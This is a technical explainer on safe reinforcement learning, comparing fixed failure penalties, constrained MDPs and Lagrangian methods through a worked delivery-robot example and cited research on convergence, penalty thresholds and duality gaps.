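# Reinforcement Learning Objectives That Make the Final Policy Safe

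## What it means for a policy to be safe after convergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It has worked well in games and robotics, where the score is usually easy to count, such as points won, distance covered or parcels delivered. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some ways of earning a high score break equipment or hurt people.

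García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning to score well in problems where it matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety throughout learning and safety of the finished system are different requirements, and this definition allows either or both. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, require the constraints to be satisfied in both training and deployment. Many methods have a narrower aim, which is mostly to produce a system that is safe once training ends. They change what the learner maximises by adding a penalty for failure, a limit on harm or extra weight on bad outcomes.

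### States, actions and the average score

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner observes the current state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as a simplification of a more general problem, because the learner in an MDP sees the full state of its environment, while a real robot has only its sensor readings.

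A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. It may be fixed (always turn left here) or random (turn left seven times in ten). One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the world is partly random, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The standard objective is to make the average as large as possible:

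$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore by trying different actions. A common method, $\varepsilon$-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action that currently looks best the rest of the time. The policy changes gradually with experience, and it has converged when further training no longer changes it appreciably.

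A designer can penalize harm in the reward itself or track harm and failure with a separate signal, called the cost, which might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The designer can then average the cost in the same way as the reward and set a limit on this expected cost.

The standard objective is to maximize expected return. García and Fernández call it the risk-neutral criterion because it ignores the variance of the return and every finer feature of its distribution. The objective weights each loss by its probability, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the average by 0.1, the same as a certain loss of 0.1 points. A policy can therefore be optimal by this measure and still do terribly in a few episodes.

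### A delivery robot with two roads

For example, a delivery robot at a depot can take a short road, take a long road, or stay put. The short road gives a higher return if the robot completes the trip, but it is ten times as likely as the long road to end in a crash. A crash ends the trip with return 0.

| Choice | Return without a crash | Crash probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
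| Long road | 6 | 0.005 | 5.97 |
| Staying put | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The short road's average return is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and the long road's is 0.995 × 6 = 5.97, so a robot that maximises expected return takes the short road. Over a thousand trips it would crash about 50 times, compared with about 5 on the long road. The long road would have the better average only if the short road's crash probability *p* were above 0.403, the point at which 10 × (1 − *p*) falls to 5.97.

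This MDP has three actions and one decision per episode, so discounting plays no role and a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1. Randomising cannot raise the expected return above 9.5, because a mixed policy earns a weighted average of the three actions' expected returns, which are 9.5, 5.97 and 1. If a crash has a cost of 1, each action's expected cost equals its crash probability. The reward treats a crash only as a lost delivery. A crash returns 0, one point less than never leaving the depot, regardless of what the robot was worth or who was in its way.

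More training would not help either, because the 0.05 and the 0.005 are properties of the roads, not results of the robot's inexperience. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction across the field. A hole in a fixed place is dangerous only until the learner knows where it is, since an experienced policy goes around it every time. If the floor beside the hole is slippery, some danger remains however much the learner knows. Of the 178 risk factors the paper counts in 72 papers from 2017 to 2022, 90 come from missing knowledge alone and the other 88 also involve randomness. A converged policy could therefore, in principle, reduce its failures to zero for about half of the dangers that researchers study. For the rest, it has to choose how much risk to take or keep away altogether.

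### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning by what a method alters, and later surveys have kept their scheme. Some methods alter the optimisation criterion. In place of plain expected return the learner maximises one of these:

- the worst-case return;
- a balance of return against some measure of risk, such as the variance or the probability of reaching an error state;
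- the expected return subject to explicit constraints;
- a yardstick borrowed from finance, such as value at risk.

Other methods keep expected return as the objective and change how the learner explores. They use outside knowledge (a good starting point, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice), or they use a risk measure to guide which actions the learner tries.

García and Fernández remark that most work that changes the optimization criterion aims for a safe final policy rather than safe exploration during learning. Their examples are the worst-case learners of Heger and of Gaskett and the risk-sensitive learner of Mihatsch and Neuneier. They add that, for a designer with this aim, the learner's exploration strategy hardly matters for safety.

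The delivery robot shows how much that attitude leaves out. Suppose it already prefers the long road but still explores with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, choosing evenly among the three options on its exploratory trips. Its crash probability is then 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.005 + 0)/3, or about 0.0063. Once the designer switches exploration off, the probability drops to 0.005, which is the only figure that matters to someone who cares only about the final policy. The gap is small because the robot has nearly finished learning. A robot that has just started learning and still picks all three options evenly crashes with a probability of about 0.018.

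A changed objective rarely delivers more than this because it sets how heavily a crash counts but contains no information about where crashes happen. García and Fernández argue that in high-risk environments a learner without outside knowledge cannot avoid bad situations completely, because it has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. For example, a method that Geibel and Wysotzki published in 2005 subtracts from the return a multiple of the probability that an episode ends in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a company bankruptcy. The learner estimates that probability from its own episodes, so it has to enter error states repeatedly before the estimate is accurate enough to guide its behavior.

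García and Fernández acknowledge that the division is not clean. A new objective changes which actions look best, and therefore changes the exploration too. Constraints are the hardest case to classify. A constrained learner still maximises expected return, so one could fairly claim that the criterion has not changed, but García and Fernández count it as changed because the constraint narrows the set of policies the learner may choose from. They also credit constraints with keeping exploration inside that narrower set, which would make training safe as well. This holds only if the learner can tell beforehand which policies satisfy the constraint. A learner that has to find this out from its own crashes will violate the constraint during training.

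A method that changes exploration can also be close to one that changes the optimization criterion. Gehring and Precup's 2013 method keeps the ordinary objective and steers exploration towards states where outcomes are predictable. This biases the choice of actions but guarantees nothing about them. García and Fernández point out that turning the preference into a constraint would move the method to the criterion-changing half of their scheme, though it would also make it a different algorithm with different results.

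Research has since leaned towards changing the criterion, especially by adding constraints. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues sorted 72 papers by the 2015 scheme and found that the constrained criterion was the most common approach, with 18 studies. Overall, the literature favoured long-run safety over reducing violations during exploration. They found no worst-case studies, perhaps partly because their search terms included "safe" and "risk" but not "robust". Kushwaha and colleagues now describe the constrained MDP, an MDP with limits on expected costs, as the prevalent formalism.

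### Only the last policy, or every policy

Sorting by what a method alters leaves open what the method achieves. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort by the result. Training passes through a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$. Write $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the set of policies that meet the safety requirement, whatever the requirement is. Then:

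- **Safe after convergence** means that $\pi_n \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}$. Earlier policies may lie outside the set.
- **Safe during training** means that $\pi_i \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for every $i \le n$.

Zhao and colleagues give these definitions for requirements that must hold at every step, but the distinction applies to any requirement that a policy either meets or fails, including a limit on average cost. Safety during training implies safety after convergence, because the final policy is one of the policies in the training sequence.

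Suppose the robot's owner accepts the long road and rules out the short one. A learner that takes the short road for its first hundred trips and the long road from then on is safe after convergence but not during training. It will crash about five times in those first hundred trips, which safety after convergence, the weaker condition, allows. Neither condition rules out crashes altogether. A robot that always takes the long road is safe during training by this owner's standard, and it still crashes once in 200 trips on average. The definitions only classify policies, and how many accidents an acceptable policy may cause depends entirely on the owner's requirement.

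Safety during training depends on knowledge that someone must supply. Zhao and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, the designer specifies in advance a set of policies known to be safe, and the algorithm pulls the policy back whenever an update takes it outside that set. In the second, the learner starts from a single policy known to be safe and widens its range only as it gathers enough evidence that the wider range is safe. Both methods make the learner cautious, and the first requires considerable prior knowledge of the environment. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for updating a trained policy without losing its safety, uses a region of the policy's parameters in which every setting gives a safe policy, so an update of any size is safe if it stays inside that region.

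Methods that aim to make only the final policy safe typically discourage unsafe behaviour with soft penalties and do not restrict exploration. According to Zhao and colleagues, these methods need weaker assumptions, scale more easily to complicated systems, and often achieve a better reward because the learner can visit unsafe states and learn from them. However, they usually have no theoretical guarantee of safety, even for the final policy.

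Some designers deliberately require safety only by the end of training, which is a weaker requirement than safety throughout. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that enforcing the full constraint from the start makes early exploration inefficient. Their algorithm first gives the learner an extra safety budget, which loosens the constraint on unsafe transitions, then tightens the constraint as training goes on. They report that the policy gradually comes to meet the cost limit in the final stage of training.

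A converged policy can still be unsafe, even if the algorithm was designed to respect a constraint. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes experiments with three well-known algorithms on tasks from Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark for safe learning. TRPO has no safety term, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO try to respect a constraint. All three learned to do the task, but they violated the safety constraint during training and even after convergence. This is unsurprising for TRPO. For the other two, the result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because the paper reports violations episode by episode, which is a stricter measure than the average cost that such methods usually try to limit. The final policy still has to be tested against the requirement that matters, since the end of training is not evidence that the policy is safe or unsafe.

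### When safety at the end is enough

The choice between guaranteeing safety throughout training and guaranteeing it only after convergence depends on how much harm a failure does while the system is still learning. Zhao and colleagues consider safety after convergence highly valuable wherever the risks before convergence can be contained. A simulator contains them well, since a crash there only takes some computing time and a reset. They also value it for tasks where an unskilled system can do little harm but becomes more dangerous as it improves.

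However, the simulator has to be faithful. García and Fernández warn that what a system learns in simulation often does not carry over to reality, because heavy optimisation exploits the simplifications that every simulator contains. A policy that converges in a simulator is only known to meet its safety requirement there. If the model of the long road leaves out an icy bend, the 0.005 may not hold on the real road.

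The weaker promise covers much less on real equipment, where crashes during training are real. If the delivery robot tries each road 200 times to learn which is safer, it can expect eleven crashes, ten of them on the short road. There is still a better than one-in-three chance (0.995 to the power of 200 is about 0.37) that it never crashes on the long road and so estimates that road's risk as zero. Measuring rarer failures takes even more real trips.

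Some failures also end the learning. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own from a crash. MDP theory often assumes that the learner can get back from any state to any other, which is false for many risky tasks. After an unrecoverable failure, the learner can no longer reach the optimal policy, so a guarantee about the converged policy may no longer apply. The owner of a fleet of cheap robots in a fenced yard might accept eleven crashes during learning. With one expensive helicopter, or with pedestrians on the road, the safety requirement has to hold from the first trip. The learner then has to get the missing knowledge from a model of the machine, a teacher, or a shield that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, rather than from its own failures.

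## Adding a fixed penalty for failure to the reward

The simplest change to the objective is to charge for failure. The designer picks a measure of risk $\rho(\pi)$ and a weight $k$, fixes both before training starts, and has the learner maximize

$$J(\pi) - k\,\rho(\pi)$$

The most direct risk measure is the probability that an episode ends in failure. With this measure, $k$ is the penalty for each failure, so the designer can simply add $-k$ to the reward whenever a failure occurs.

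### Estimating the probability of failure

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) marks some states as error states, which end the episode, and defines the risk of a state as the probability that the policy, starting from there, ends in one of them. In one example, a chemical plant may explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to count an explosion that could kill people as lost yield. A large negative reward for exploding would usually teach the policy to avoid it, but the designer would not know how likely an explosion still was.

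Their learner therefore keeps a separate account of risk. It receives a cost of 1 if an episode ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. An episode's total cost is then either 1 or 0, and its average is the failure probability. This means the learner can estimate risk in the same way as it estimates return, by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate a little towards what the next step reveals. After taking action $u$ in state $x$ and arriving in $x'$, it updates

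$$\bar{Q}(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar{Q}(x,u) + \alpha\left[\bar{r} + \bar{Q}(x',u^*)\right]$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the estimated risk, $\bar{r}$ is the cost just received, $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $u^*$ is the action that currently looks best in $x'$. A second table, $Q$, tracks the return. The learner ranks actions by $\xi Q - \bar{Q}$, where $\xi$ is the weight on return. If the learner discounts return and risk equally, this is the same as penalizing each failure by $1/\xi$.

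Suppose the delivery robot starts with risk estimates of 0 and uses $\alpha$ = 0.1. Its estimate for the short road stays at 0 until the first crash, which takes 20 trips on average. The estimate then jumps to 0.1, twice the true risk, and shrinks by a tenth after every safe trip. Settling near 0.05 takes a smaller learning rate and many more crashes. A heavier penalty has no effect before the first crash, because any weight times an estimated risk of 0 is 0. In a longer task, the risk estimates also have to spread backwards, first to the state just before the crash and then, over later updates, to the states that lead there. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticizes the method for needing these repeated failures.

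In Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the user sets an acceptable risk $\omega$ and the learner finds $\xi$. It starts at $\xi$ = 0, where only risk counts, and raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearning each time, until the risk exceeds $\omega$. They tested this with $\omega$ = 0.13 on a 6 × 6 grid with 11 error squares along two edges, where the learner slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time. The policy with the highest return averaged 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit when started from two of the squares outside the error zone. The policy with the lowest risk averaged 0.442 and stayed within the limit from all of them. The search stopped at $\xi$ = 0.64, with a policy between these two.

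The larger test was a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to hold the outflow near a target for 16 steps while keeping the tank level within bounds. When it was allowed a 10% chance of leaving the bounds, its average squared deviation from the target was 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier, mostly analytical solution. Variance would have been a useless measure of risk here, because a constant outflow at the target has the best possible return and no variance, whatever happens to the tank level. When the task also limited the concentrations in the tank, the lowest risk of failure the learner attained was 0.062, even with no weight on return.

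García and Fernández argue that methods of this kind distort the learner's estimates, so the true long-term value of an action is lost and the policy may become too pessimistic. This criticism applies most clearly to a penalty mixed into the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner keeps separate tables for return and risk and combines them only to rank actions, so a designer can still see the policy's return and risk separately.

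### The delivery robot with a price on crashes

With a penalty of $k$ per crash, the short road is worth 9.5 − 0.05$k$ on average and the long road 5.97 − 0.005$k$. Staying put is always worth 1.

| Penalty per crash | Short road | Long road | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 5.97 | 1 | Short road |
| 50 | 7.0 | 5.72 | 1 | Short road |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5.47 | 1 | Long road |
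| 500 | −15.5 | 3.47 | 1 | Long road |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 0.97 | 1 | Staying put |

The short road and the long road are equally good when 0.045$k$ = 3.53, at a penalty of about 78.4. The long road and staying put are equally good when 0.005$k$ = 4.97, at a penalty of 994. Any penalty between those two values gives the same policy, which is to take the long road. A penalty of 50 might seem severe to a designer because it is five times the value of a completed short trip, but the robot would still take the short road and crash once in 20 trips.

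These thresholds depend on the units of reward and cost. Both would double if the designer doubled every delivery reward, or if the designer recorded a crash as a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports the same effect in a grid world with holes, where a smaller cost for falling in required a larger weight to produce similar behavior.

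Suppose the owner accepts a crash on at most 2% of trips. The best policy takes the short road with probability 1/3 and the long road otherwise. Its crash probability is 0.05/3 + 2 × 0.005/3 = 0.02, and its expected return is about 7.15. No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is below 78.4, always taking the short road scores higher, and if it is above 78.4, always taking the long road does. At exactly 78.4, both roads and every mixture of them score 5.58, so training could end at any of these policies, including mixtures that crash on 4% of trips. Geibel and Wysotzki's search would not find the 2% policy either, because it is restricted to deterministic policies. With $\omega$ = 0.02 it would choose the long road, which uses only a quarter of the permitted risk and has an expected return 1.18 points lower per trip.

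### When a large enough penalty guarantees safety

The picture is much better if the owner wants no failures at all and the world allows it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is then enough. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the dynamics are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result;
- rewards are bounded;
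- the system starts in a state from which some policy can avoid failure forever;
- once failure has become unavoidable, it arrives within some maximum time $T_f$.

Under these conditions, there is a threshold $p^*$ such that every optimal policy avoids failure forever whenever the penalty exceeds $p^*$. Each of these policies also has the highest return of any policy that never fails. In theory, raising the penalty further does not reduce this return, because the penalty applies only when a policy fails.

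The last assumption concerns the delay between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this delay with a car that is still some distance from a pedestrian but already going too fast to stop in time. The penalty comes only when the car hits the pedestrian, so discounting makes it count less against the earlier mistake of driving too fast.

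Their own threshold follows from comparing two extreme cases. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let failure follow at most $H$ steps after the point of no return. After a failure the learner receives $-C$ at every step forever. An action that crosses the point of no return can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. An action that stays on the safe side can at worst lead to $r_{\min}$ forever. Multiplying both discounted totals by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe action wins whenever

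$$(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H} C < r_{\min}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values:

| Discount factor | Steps from no return to failure | $C$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 |

A learner with a short time horizon needs a very large penalty when failure takes a long time to happen. Massiani and colleagues show the same exponential growth with a robot that drives on a shelf and can fall off the edge. For the settings in their plots, with the learner's time horizon fixed at 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one.

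A longer horizon does not always solve the problem. If the task reward is negative while the system is safe, for instance because each second subtracts from the reward, a learner with a longer horizon adds up more of those negative rewards, and failing early to avoid them can give a higher return. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that had to hold its orbit, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 at the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded being near the right altitude regardless of speed, the satellite could collect reward on its way to a crash, and the penalty had to reach 111. When they subtracted reward for high speed instead, the penalty had to reach 136. Extra rewards that a designer adds to speed up learning can therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

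The designer rarely knows $T_f$ or $H$. Thomas and colleagues assume 10 steps and recompute $C$ during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. *ROSARL* (2023) describes a learner that estimates the penalty from the rewards and values it has seen. Whenever the learner enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the current estimate.

These results are more limited when outcomes are random. The delivery robot's only policy with no risk is to stay put. A penalty above 994 makes that policy optimal, so the guarantee holds but the robot delivers nothing. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if there is still a set of states where the system can avoid failure under any disturbance. Otherwise, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend a limit on risk instead. *The Weakest Link* (2026) gives a similar condition for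 penalties that grow without limit. The optimal policy avoids the penalized region only if some policy can satisfy the constraint.

Thomas and colleagues sketch, but do not test, an extension to random dynamics. It separates actions whose lowest achievable failure probability is below some level $p$ from the rest, and assumes that the rest fail within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. With non-negative rewards, their inequalities have a solution only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But they remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which is true if some action's risk is exactly $p$, and in that case no penalty works. The extension therefore requires a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks. The two roads have such a gap, with risks of 0.5% and 5%, but a task with a continuous range of speeds or distances probably would not.

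### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should state it as a constraint and solve the constrained problem instead of optimizing a weighted sum. The paper is about deep learning in general, and its experiments are in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples.

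They start with the problem of minimizing cos $x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2, subject to sin $x$ ≤ 0.5, which has the solution $x$ = π/6. Now suppose we replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize cos $x$ + $c$ sin $x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin $x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos $x$ larger than necessary. At $c$ = 1, the two endpoints tie. The delivery robot's 2% policy is at least among the policies that tie at 78.4, but here the right answer is not optimal for any weight. A weighted sum can miss solutions in this way whenever the problem is not convex, and training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

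They also object that the weight is hard to tune. It sets how much harm is accepted in exchange for performance, but the designer can find out how much harm results only by training a model. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that left half of a network's parameters at zero. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that works, so the result shows only that a suitable weight is hard to find.

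Their third objection is about accountability, and I think it is the hardest to answer with better engineering.

Lowering the penalty for crashes has the same effect as relaxing a stated limit on them, but it can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing the limit visibly changes the requirement. If an engineer cut the delivery robot's penalty from 100 to 70, the crash rate would rise tenfold without breaking any documented limit.

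Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit quantities the designer merely wants to discourage, with no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable, that penalties work with existing training methods, and that moderate tuning often gives adequate results. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may still violate it in use.

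Massiani and colleagues show that if the requirement is zero failures and their assumptions hold, any penalty above a threshold works, so the designer does not have to find an exact weight. They also cite a benchmark on Safety Gym in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO, an algorithm built for constraints. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports experiments in which a large enough penalty, combined with a bonus for varied actions, produced policies that stayed away from the edge of the failure region, where few safe actions remain, and so coped better with noise in their actions.

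A very large penalty causes problems during training. According to *CSPO* (2026), large coefficients make the learner's updates noisier and can make the policy overly conservative. In the experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a larger $C$ led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower progress on the task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison methods, and started the quadrotor version from a policy that could already follow its path, to avoid poor early exploration. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the policy, because changing the network's estimates for states where failure is unavoidable can also change its estimates for safe states.

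### Charging only for the excess

Ramirez and colleagues exempt one kind of penalty from their criticism, the kind that charges only for exceeding the limit. For the delivery robot with a 2% limit, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) - k\,\max\bigl(0,\ \rho(\pi) - 0.02\bigr)$$

Every weight above 78.4 now selects the policy that takes the short road one time in three, and a weight of 1,000 no longer keeps the robot at the depot. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a general result of this type, in which the weight must be at least as large as the largest of the constraints' optimal multipliers. For the robot, that multiplier is 78.4, the return it gains per unit of extra crash probability when it switches from the long road to the short one.

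According to CSPO's analysis, a smooth penalty such as the square of the excess typically matches the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. With a squared excess and a weight of $k$, the robot's best crash probability is 0.02 + 39.2/$k$ once $k$ is above about 1,300, so at a weight of 10,000 it still crashes on 2.4% of trips.

Penalizing only the crash probability above 2% is harder than penalizing each crash. The outcome of a single trip doesn't show whether the policy's crash probability is above 2%. The learner has to estimate that probability over many trips and update the estimate whenever the policy changes, so the designer cannot simply add a fixed number to the reward.

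## Limiting expected cost with an adjustable penalty

A learner that estimates its crash rate over many trips can also use the estimate to set the penalty. The designer chooses the largest acceptable crash rate, and training raises the penalty while the estimated rate is above that limit and lowers it while the rate is below. These algorithms are called Lagrangian methods. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), they dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, in which the learner does not build a predictive model of its environment.

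### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard reference for the underlying problem is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Following Altman, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$, written $J_C(\pi)$, uses the same discounting as its expected return $J(\pi)$. With a single cost and a limit $d$, the problem is

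$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible.

If there are only a few states and actions and the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming gives an exact solution. The designer stops treating the policy as the unknown and solves for how often the system takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

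$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\Bigl[\Pr(s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a) + \gamma\,\Pr(s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a) + \gamma^2\,\Pr(s_2 = s,\ a_2 = a) + \cdots\Bigr]$$

Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s$$

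Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The last line makes the frequencies consistent, because the system can only be in a state if it started there or moved there in the previous step. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$ gives the probability the policy should assign to action $a$ in that state.

The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, so its frequencies are just the probabilities of taking the short road ($x$), taking the long road ($y$) and staying put ($z$). With a crash limit of 0.02, the linear program is

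$$\max\ 9.5x + 5.97y + z \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.05x + 0.005y \le 0.02, \quad x+y+z = 1, \quad x,y,z \ge 0$$

A linear program of this kind always has a best solution at a corner of the region that the limits allow. This region has four corners:

| Short road | Long road | Staying put | Crash probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 4.4 |
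| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 5.97 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.02 | 7.15 |

The best policy, in the last row, is the mixture that no fixed penalty could single out. Always taking the long road leaves some of the allowed risk unused, and randomizing lets the robot use it on short trips. An MDP without a cost limit never requires randomizing, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a longer task with one cost limit, counting the non-zero frequencies at a corner shows that an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state. In the robot's case, the owner can get the same averages without randomizing by sending it down the short road on every third trip.

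### The multiplier and the duality gap

A learning robot does not know the transition probabilities, and most interesting tasks have far too many states for a linear program. Lagrangian methods therefore move the limit into the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ as the price of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so maximizing $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the maximum value of $L$ over all policies. This value is never below the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has $J_C(\pi) \le d$, so the penalty term cannot reduce its $L$ below its return. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. The duality gap is the difference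 between the lowest bound and the best feasible return.

For the robot, each of the three actions gives one line:

$$D(\lambda) = \max\{\,9.5 - 0.03\lambda,\ \ 5.97 + 0.015\lambda,\ \ 1 + 0.02\lambda\,\}$$

The bound is lowest at $\lambda \approx 78.4$, where the lines for the two roads cross at 7.15. This equals the return of the best policy in the linear program, so the gap is zero. If the owner allowed only deterministic policies, the best feasible return would drop to 5.97 but the bound would stay at 7.15, leaving a gap of 1.18. The cosine problem that Ramirez and colleagues use to argue against fixed penalties also has a gap, because its constrained minimum is 0.866 but the best bound from any weight is 0.5.

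Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that CMDPs have no gap under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must meet every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. The result is not obvious, since return is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof considers the best achievable return as a function of the limit, and runs as follows:

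1. Take two different limits and the best policy for each.
2. Average the state-action frequencies of the two policies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so some policy produces exactly this average.
3. Return and cost are linear in the frequencies, so the new policy's return and cost are the averages of the old ones.
4. The best return at an intermediate limit is therefore at least the corresponding average of the two best returns. This makes the function concave, and a standard theorem then says that the gap is zero.

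The robot's best return rises by 994 per unit of crash probability as the crash limit increases from zero to 0.005 and the long road replaces staying put. It then rises by 78.4 per unit up to a limit of 0.05, as the short road replaces the long one, and is flat after that. The slope at the chosen limit is the optimal multiplier. A crash limit of zero fails Slater's condition, since no policy can have a crash probability below zero. The robot's problem still has no duality gap there, because finite linear programs don't need the condition, but the theorem for general state spaces doesn't cover a limit of zero.

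Neural networks bring back a small gap. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match every policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of $\epsilon$, the gap is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant grows with the size of the rewards and of the multipliers, and at $\gamma$ = 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that many networks used in practice are not this flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot take one road a third of the time and another road two thirds of the time without sometimes driving between them.

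### Alternating between policy and multiplier

The algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyze has two steps, which it repeats. It trains a policy to maximize $L$ at the current multiplier, then measures that policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ = 500. The robot takes the short road and exceeds the limit by 0.03, so each update raises the multiplier by 15. After six updates the multiplier is 90 and the robot switches to the long road. This puts it 0.015 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 7.5 per update until the robot switches back to the short road.

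Training a policy fully for each value of the multiplier $\lambda$ takes a lot of computation, so most implementations update the policy and $\lambda$ together, changing $\lambda$ more slowly. The convergence proofs usually rely on this difference in speed.

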